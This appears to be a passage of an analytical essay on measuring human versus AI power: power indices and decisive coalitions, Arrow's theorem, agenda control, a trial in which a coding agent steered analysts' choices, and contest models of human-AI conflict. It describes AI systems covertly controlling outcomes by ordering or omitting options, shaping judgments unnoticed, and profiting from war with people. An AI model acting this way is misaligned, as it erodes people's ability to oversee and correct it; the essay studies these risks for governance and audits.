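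A coalition can be decisive without voting. If a hospital discharges patients whenever two doctors agree, those two doctors are decisive for a discharge. Moon and Boudreaux can therefore apply their measures to many kinds of decisions, including some made without a vote.

### One committee, measured in several ways

A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. The distribution can be read as the number of decisive coalitions and who belongs to them.

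Suppose three people decide on proposals by simple majority, and an AI system then joins them or replaces one of them. The table counts the coalitions that can pass a proposal.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people | Shapley-Shubik index: each person, AI | Banzhaf index: each person, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 4 | 3 pairs | 3 | 1/3, none | 1/2, none |
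| AI replaces one person | 4 | 3 pairs | 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| AI joins with one vote | 5 | 4 groups of three | 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| AI joins with two votes | 8 | 3 pairs, 1 group of three | 1 | 1/6, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| AI joins with a veto, and two people must also agree | 4 | 3 groups of three | 0 | 1/6, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |

When the AI replaces one of the three people, neither of the other two loses power on either index. But three different pairs of people could originally pass a proposal, and now only one pair can.

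When the AI joins with one vote, a proposal needs three votes out of four, so the minimal coalitions grow from two members to three, while people's combined Shapley-Shubik index falls from 1 to 3/4. Coalition size would be misleading by itself here, because larger minimal coalitions often mean that power is more widely shared.

The last two rows give the best reason to look at composition. Each person has the same power in both committees, on either index. Yet the three people can pass a proposal without the AI when it has two votes, but not when it has a veto. The AI's Banzhaf index is lower when it has the veto.

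A full list of minimal coalitions contains enough information to calculate both indices, because every other decisive coalition is a minimal one with extra members. But the list is hard to produce. The IMF has 191 members and more than 10⁵⁷ winning coalitions under simple majority rule. Petróczy could compute indices for a body of that size, but nobody could inspect its coalitions one by one.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose influence. The committee example illustrates two of them: human disenfranchisement, where fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, where AI systems gain decision-making power. SKAI is a case of the second if its vote on the Samruk-Kazyna board counts. Disenfranchisement can happen even when no AI is a member. If an organisation automates most of its work and cuts a five-person committee to one person, every decisive coalition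 still consists of people, and their combined Shapley-Shubik index remains 1. The loss appears in the size metric, because the minimal coalition shrinks from three people to one.

The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach human decision-makers.

### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux also describe a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. No group could then decide anything unless it included every member of that coalition.

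This resembles a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Patty and Penn (2015), in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, summarise it as showing that, with three or more options, any voting system that meets some minimal conditions of fairness will sometimes fail to produce "rational" outcomes. The conditions, in one common version, are:

- Members may rank the options in any order.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
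- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member always gets their way.

A rational outcome here is a consistent ranking, meaning that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Dropping the last condition removes the conflict, but only dictatorships satisfy the remaining conditions.

The usual proof shrinks a decisive coalition until one person is left. By the second condition, all the members together are decisive. Any decisive coalition of two or more people can be split into two parts, G and H. Suppose G ranks the options x, y, z, H ranks them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, x, y. The collective ranking puts y above z, because G and H both prefer y to z and are decisive together. If it also puts x above z, G has prevailed although everyone else prefers z to x. If it does not, consistency requires y to be above x, and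 H has prevailed although everyone else prefers x to y. Under Arrow's conditions, a group that can prevail over everyone else on one pair can do so on every pair, so either G or H is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person.

Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow’s theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, examines a more abstract version of this argument by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann. They showed that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, which means that exactly one of any group and its complement is decisive, and the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. In a finite body, these overlaps narrow to a single member, the dictator.

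Moon and Boudreaux's description is broader, because their final coalition could have several members. Suppose three people treat two options as tied unless all three prefer the same one. Together, the three are the only minimal coalition and are decisive for every choice, but nobody has lost control to an AI system. A human dictator would also fit the description. The end state is therefore a loss of human agency only if the final coalition includes AI systems or has very few human members.

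### Would the end state be reached?

Arrow's theorem compares rules but does not predict how they change. An institution can keep using a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions, as majority voting does when it produces inconsistent rankings. RAND's *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* proposes that the untidy procedures economists observe in real politics all break at least one condition, and that this helps keep democratic decisions stable without a dictator.

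To show that an institution would move towards the end state, a model would need to explain why the institution's decisive coalitions keep shrinking and why nobody reverses the trend. In their summary, Moon and Boudreaux offer the end state only as a reference point for monitoring how far the process has gone, and they attribute the idea of a point of no return to "several theories".

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the end state hypothetical and gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. All three are plausible claims about AI systems and institutions, but they don't follow from the mathematics of coalitions.

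Gafni (2025) comes closer to a theory of change by studying groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. A rule is "self-maintaining" if no other rule can replace it in this way. Gafni proves that only dictatorship is self-maintaining when members' future preferences are random, independent and unbiased. A dictator always gets their preferred result, so they have no reason to give up the rule. The result is a reason to be wary of rules that are easy to amend, but it assumes independent preferences, which people who expected to share interests against AI systems would not have.

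In a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), people's capacity to govern falls below a threshold from which it cannot recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These estimates deserve little weight because the model assumes a feedback loop in which lost skills lead to more delegation. The simulation can work out the consequences of that loop but cannot show that it exists.

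### Choosing the winner without a vote

Suppose Kim, Lee and Max must choose between options A, B and C. Kim ranks them A, B, C; Lee ranks them B, C, A; and Max ranks them C, A, B. In votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

An AI system with no vote decides which two options the committee compares first. The winner then faces the remaining option.

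| First vote | Remaining option | Final winner if people vote for the option they prefer | Final winner if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

If people vote for the option they prefer, the option that enters last always wins, so the AI can choose any result. If people look ahead, the AI can still get any result it wants, but it has to choose a different order. For example, when A faces B first, Kim can see that A would then lose to C, whereas B would beat C. Kim therefore votes for B, and B wins.

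Throughout, each person has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/2, and the AI has zero on both. The RAND metrics don't change either, because any two people who agreed on an option could get it under any order by voting for it each time. The AI has influence only because the people disagree, and neither the indices nor a list of decisive coalitions takes that disagreement into account.

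The order matters only when preferences form a cycle. If three people rank three options at random, this happens in 12 of 216 possible cases, or under 6 per cent. In every other case, one option beats both others and wins in any order.

Leaving an option out is a more dependable way to control the result. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, an AI that must offer the committee two options can get B chosen by omitting A. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. Letting any member add an option would help only if someone thought of A.

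### Garrett and Tsebelis's criticism

Political scientists argued about these gaps in the 1990s, when many were using power indices to study the European Union's Council of Ministers. In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1996) objected that the indices leave out what governments want and who writes the proposals.

Garrett and Tsebelis's main example has seven governments with one vote each and a quota of five. A power index gives each government 1/7 of the power. Garrett and Tsebelis instead place the governments on a line, numbered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. They argue that governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never form a coalition without government 5, because any change that suited those five would suit government 5 too. Only three of the 21 possible five-member coalitions have no such gap: 1 to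 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Counting how often each government appears in these three gives 1/15 of the power to governments 1 and 7, 2/15 to 2 and 6, and 3/15 to each of the three in the middle.

They also argued that the ability to make proposals that are hard to amend is at least as important as the power to veto them. For example, suppose the existing policy is at 0 on the same line, each government votes for whichever policy is closer to its own position, and nobody can amend a proposal. Government 3 will accept anything below 6, since 6 and 0 are equally far from 3. Governments 4 to 7 will too. An AI system that drafted the proposals could get a policy just under 6 adopted to maximize integration, or a policy at 1 to keep integration low. Each government's index would be the same in both cases.

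In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) defended the indices, especially Banzhaf's. They pointed out that Garrett and Tsebelis ruled out gaps only among the governments voting yes. If every government votes for the policy closer to its own position, there can be no gaps among those voting no either. This excludes the coalition of 2 to 6, because governments 1 and 7, at opposite ends of the line, would both be voting no.

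Only the coalitions of governments 1 to 5 and 3 to 7 then remain. Repeating Garrett and Tsebelis's count gives each of the three middle governments 1/5 of the power and each of the other four 1/10. The correction changes their figures but not their main point, since governments in the middle still have a larger share of influence than of votes.

Felsenthal and Machover accepted that the indices leave out preferences, and they wanted a single approach to cover both formal power and the power members have once their preferences are known. Garrett and Tsebelis had replied to a similar objection by arguing that European governments' preferences are fairly stable, so analysts have no reason to ignore them. Whether to include preferences therefore depends partly on how well anyone can predict them. A council designing a rule for AI members that do not yet exist would know much less about their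 aims than the Council of Ministers knew about Britain's.

Felsenthal and Machover answered the objection about procedures by saying that analysts can combine several voting games into a larger one, for example to represent a law that needs the approval of both the Council and the European Parliament. This works for some kinds of agenda control. An AI system that can keep any proposal off the ballot has a veto in practice, so its Banzhaf index is 1/2 instead of zero, as in the last row of the committee table. But a game in which members can only vote yes or no cannot represent the order of votes between A, B and C.

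*More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999) rejects the whole approach because it fails to represent institutions. That seems too strong, because a dummy is powerless even under the most favourable agenda. A zero on the index is informative about someone whose only influence is a vote, but much less so about an AI system that also drafts the options.

### Influence through advice

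An AI system may not even need to control the options to influence a decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The analysts made four decisions about their methods, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

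The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reversing the agent's preference changed the probability that they chose a given option by 72 percentage points. Only the analysts could vote, so the agent's formal power was zero, but its preference settled most of these decisions.

The effect seems to have carried over to the policy advice. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent's assigned preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which could be due to chance.

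Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking people whether they are still in control may therefore reveal very little.

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the agent was Claude Code, one of the company's own products. Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. The analysts also worked alone, whereas members of a committee might challenge advice that one person would accept.

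### Participation thresholds and agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, at least in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could include the composition of these coalitions among its measures of AI risk.

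The wording of a threshold would matter a great deal. A rule requiring at least two people in every decisive coalition would still allow the committee in which the AI has a veto. A stronger rule would also require at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of people. Even under that rule, an AI system with no vote could choose the winner in the example with Kim, Lee and Max.

An early response came from Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group. In The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), he called on Congress to pass laws guaranteeing human authority over military targeting, nuclear command, policing, medical triage and major financial systems. He also wanted NIST to set enforceable thresholds and wrote that RAND had specifically recommended this. In its summary, RAND more cautiously asks policymakers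 to consider thresholds and asks NIST only to measure.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track their decisive coalitions over time and to develop tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making. In June 2026, Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were working on "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use whenever a new model came out. He suggested watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the system handles.

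A low override rate may mean that a system's advice is good or that people have stopped checking it. An audit could separate these explanations by using coin flips, as Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial did, to assign which option the system favours on evenly balanced questions. If people's choices followed the assigned option, their approval would be a weak check on the system. The same audit could test Boudreaux's habit of writing down his own ideas before he consults a model.

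Another recommendation is to assess whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. It could test this by occasionally making some decisions without AI and comparing their speed and quality with earlier results. A hospital or power company would probably have to start with simulated cases, since a team that had lost its skills could do real harm during the test.

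## When resources are traded or fought over, not voted on

Power indices need a quota, and most uses of resources don't involve one. A company with a fifth of the world's computing power can use it without winning a vote, just as people can use their land or money. Company shares and DAO tokens are exceptions because they usually carry votes. The sudden losses of power in the voting examples came from crossing a quota, so they are a poor guide to what happens when people trade resources or fight over them. If property is secure, influence can be proportional to a share of resources, but in a conflict it can fall much faster than the share.

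### An auction of distant galaxies

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model of a proportional market, which it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. After AI has advanced very quickly, the people who hold power bid for resources in space. There are three kinds of bidder:

- "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
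- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched.
- Easygoers care about the Milky Way but not much about anything further away.

Easygoers bid up prices nearby, while distant resources stay cheap and go to the bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and both kinds of bidder are equally rich on average, then:

Bodhisattvas' share of distant resources = B / (R + B)

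With 24 bodhisattvas and 76 rivals, the bodhisattvas get 24 per cent. If one of them drops out, they get 23 per cent, so there is no sudden loss.

How much of a resource a group gets depends on its share of the bidding for it, which can be much larger than its share of the population. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival for distant resources, the bodhisattvas can expect to get half of those resources, because nearly everyone else is bidding for something closer.

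The same rule could apply to people and AI systems if we count money instead of bidders. Suppose people have 20 per cent of all wealth and AI systems have 80 per cent.

| Part of their wealth people bid | Part of their wealth AI systems bid | People's share of distant resources |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 20% |
| All | A quarter | 50% |
| Half | All | 11% |

Ownership also has to be fairly widespread. If only 1,000 people, chosen at random, own anything, there is an 18 per cent chance that they include at least one bodhisattva or rival. The bodhisattvas' expected share is then 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

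The auction depends on buyers being able to keep what they buy. Someone has to record who owns each galaxy and stop the losing bidders from seizing it. Forethought acknowledges that its results depend heavily on how the world is governed and what technology can do. In one version of the model, a single "destroyer" reduces the value of the future to zero, however many bodhisattvas there are. A destroyer could also use threats to extort concessions worth far more than its own wealth. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, since others could demand verifiable commitments before letting a potential destroyer leave the solar system.

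### Trading from a small share

People with a small share can do well by trading if they and the AI systems want different things. *Stratified Utopia* argues that resources are then likely to go to whoever cares about them most. Suppose there is one unit of resources near Earth and 99 units far away. People own 10 per cent of each and care mainly about the nearby unit, while AI systems value all units equally. People could give up 5 distant units for the 0.9 of the nearby unit they lack. They would then own everything near Earth, and the AI systems' total would rise from 90 units to 94.1. Even with 1 per cent of everything, people could get almost all of the nearby unit by trading away their distant resources.

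The terms of such a deal depend on what each side could get without it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a winner-takes-all fight between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate those full of suffering. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth nothing. With even chances, each side expects 50, so both would accept a compromise worth 60 to each. If the ecologists' chance of winning fell to 10 per cent, they would accept anything worth more than 10. They could still gain from a deal, but would probably get less, because compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", as the paper puts it.

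A group can also grow richer while its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while AI wealth grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years, people are more than 11 times as rich, although their share has fallen from 50 to 9 per cent. They can buy far more of anything that AI systems can produce cheaply. But if the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, people can afford less than a fifth of the land they could at the start. Similarly, Bales writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a new mining technology can increase everyone's resources, but that one owner's gain can be another's loss when easily acquired stocks are limited.

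Some bargains need many separate owners. Suppose each owner values a dollar spent on a shared goal as much as a cent spent on their own goals. If 100 equally rich owners each contribute a dollar, each gets a dollar's worth of benefit and breaks even. The deal is therefore worthwhile with more than 100 such owners, but two would never agree to it. If many AI owners merged into one, bargains that had benefited people could end, even if the human share of resources stayed the same.

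### Turning resources into a chance of winning

All these gains disappear if the stronger side can simply take what it wants. Economists model a fight over resources with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning. In the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980, side 1 has resources x, side 2 has resources y, and:

Side 1's chance of winning = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the result can also be read as the fraction of a prize that side 1 wins. The exponent m determines how much an advantage in resources matters. For example, a side with 25 per cent of the resources faces an opponent with three times as much, so if m is 3, the odds against it are 3³ to 1, or 27 to 1.

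| Side's share of resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 25% | 37% | 25% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

When m is 1, the chance of winning equals the share of resources, as in the auction. When m is above 1, the weaker side's chance is smaller than its share. Near an even split, losing one percentage point of resources reduces a side's chance of winning by about m points.

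In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) describe m as a measure of how noisy a conflict is. If m is close to zero, the result is almost a lottery. As m grows, luck matters less, until the side with more resources always wins. At that extreme, a two-sided fight works like a majority vote between two blocs.

The engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations from the First World War are an example of this extreme. In his "square law", each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other army. If 60 soldiers fight 40 equally effective ones to the end, the larger army wins with about 45 survivors, the square root of 60² − 40². The smaller army's soldiers would have to be 2.25 times as effective to fight to a draw.

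### How large is m?

The evidence is thin, so the figures for m = 3 are only an illustration. Much of the evidence comes from a collection of battles fought between 1600 and 1989. Military historians rated qualities such as morale and leadership when they already knew who had won, although Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this did not seriously distort the ratings. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because commanders send reinforcements or retreat depending on how a battle is going.

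Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles up to 1973. They estimated that increasing an attacker's numerical advantage from about 2:1 to 3:1 raised its chance of success by around 5 percentage points, while better leadership raised it by about 45 points. The small effect of numbers could mean that m is low, or that m is so high that an attacker with twice the enemy's forces is already very likely to win.

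Researchers do not agree on the right formula either. Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009) compared formulas using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles better than the main alternative. Neither set of battles closely resembles a conflict between people and AI systems, which might involve cyberattacks or control of power stations.

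### Allies, defenders and places to hide

The ratio form also works for more than two sides. Each side's chance of winning is its resources raised to the power m, divided by the sum of that term for all sides. If m is 3 and people have 40 per cent of the resources, they have a 23 per cent chance against a united AI side with the other 60 per cent. Against three AI systems with 20 per cent each, all fighting one another, people's chance is 73 per cent. They could lose this advantage if the AI systems allied against the strongest side, as in the expulsion examples.

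Defenders may have an advantage too, which Jia and Skaperdas represent by multiplying a side's term by a constant. If people have 25 per cent of the resources and m is 3, tripling their term raises their chance from 3.6 to 10 per cent. For an even chance, the constant would have to be 27.

Hirshleifer proposed a different formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

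Side 1's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^[k × (y − x)])

Here e is about 2.718, and k determines how much the difference in resources matters. If k is 0.04 and the two sides have 100 units between them, a side with 40, 25 or 10 units has about a 31, 12 or 4 per cent chance of winning, respectively. If both sides then grow tenfold, the side with 40 per cent has 400 units against 600, and its chance drops to 0.03 per cent. Under the difference form, people could therefore keep the same share of resources and still lose almost all chance of winning, whereas under the ratio form their chance would stay the same.

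A side with no resources always loses under the ratio form, but under the difference form it still gets something. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields where both sides were well informed, while the difference form suited conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who tire or become distracted.

The difference form also allows for surrender. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of resources to the contest. The other does best by committing nothing, because it still gets about 7 per cent of the prize. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, studied the same kind of contest with many players and found that at most one player fights unless there is little noise.

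### When does fighting pay?

A proportional division of property may not last if fighting favours the stronger side by more than its share. Suppose people have 25 per cent of all resources, a united AI side has 75 per cent, m is 3 and the winner takes everything. The AI side would win, on average, 96.4 per cent of whatever survives, so it would gain on average by fighting unless the war destroyed more than 22 per cent of the resources. If m were 1, any destruction would make fighting a loss on average.

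If people held only 10 per cent of the resources, the AI side would have less to take from them. It could then expect to lose more than it gained from a war that destroyed more than about 10 per cent of the total. This would protect people somewhat, but only if the AI side cared about average gains and could not win with small losses.

Bales lists several reasons why AI systems might prefer trade to war. People would probably retaliate, could use the AI systems still under their control, and might find allies among rival systems. Trade also gives each side something to lose from war. But these reasons depend on how capable AI systems become. A very advanced system might have little to gain from human labour, although it could still want land or energy that people own.

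### Barry's distinction between power and luck

So far we have assumed that people and AI systems compete for resources. If AI systems shared people's goals, people could get what they want without winning a vote, an auction or a fight.

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it was better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. You have more power if you can be decisive against more opposition. For example, if Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

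Barry's equation was success = decisiveness + luck. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) gives a precise version for voting. A voter's chance of getting the result it voted for is the chance that its vote decides the result, plus the chance that it gets that result without being decisive.

In the earlier model of a human bloc facing three equal AI blocs, people with 24 per cent of the votes are never decisive and get their way only if at least two AI blocs agree with them. With 26 per cent, they need only one to agree. The table assumes that each AI bloc decides independently whether to agree with people.

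| Chance that each AI bloc agrees with people | Human success with 24% of votes | Human success with 26% of votes | Part of the 26% bloc's success due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | 73 points |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 13 points |
| 20% | 10% | 49% | 1 point |

When AI systems nearly always share people's aims, a human bloc with no power gets its way almost as often as one with half the Shapley-Shubik power. When AI systems rarely share those aims, the bloc with no power gets its way a tenth of the time, and the bloc with half the power gets its way about half the time.

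### Is success without power enough?

On one view, people should care mainly about getting good outcomes. *Success versus decisiveness* argues that success matters more to voters than whether their own votes were decisive. If AI systems reliably provided health, safety and freedom, people might lose little by being unable to outvote them. Power over others can also be legitimate. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses this power to help them.

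The opposing view is that people need some control even while things are going well. Bales describes an account of domination, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which the ability to control others matters even if nobody uses it. On this account, AI systems that could ignore human interests whenever they chose would be a problem even if they behaved well. People could also lose their influence over the future of civilisation while living comfortably.

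The table gives a practical reason to favour the second view. If the AI blocs' chance of agreeing with people fell from 90 to 20 per cent, the powerless bloc's success would fall from 97 to 10 per cent, and the bloc could do nothing to prevent this. Power is insurance against such changes. It is worth most for decisions that people could not reverse later, and less if keeping it means giving up large benefits.

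Success can also be misleading if AI systems influence what people want. Lukes and Haglund point out that people may come to want only what seems possible, or what someone else has influenced them to want. An AI system could therefore increase people's measured success by changing what they want, without changing its own decisions.

Luck can be hard to distinguish from power. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls a group "systematically lucky" if the way society is organised regularly gives it what it wants without effort. His example is business owners in a capitalist economy, whose interests governments protect partly because voters want growth. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003), he defended the idea against Barry's criticism. Lukes and Haglund reply that calling this luck hides the political choices that created the arrangement. Business owners also constrain governments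 simply by deciding where to invest.

AI systems that share human aims would raise the same problem, because their developers would have trained them to do so. By Dowding's test, a group that is lucky but not powerful cannot respond when someone challenges its interests. People would have power over an AI system if they could still retrain or replace it after its aims had changed. Otherwise they would be relying on luck, even if people had chosen the system's original aims.
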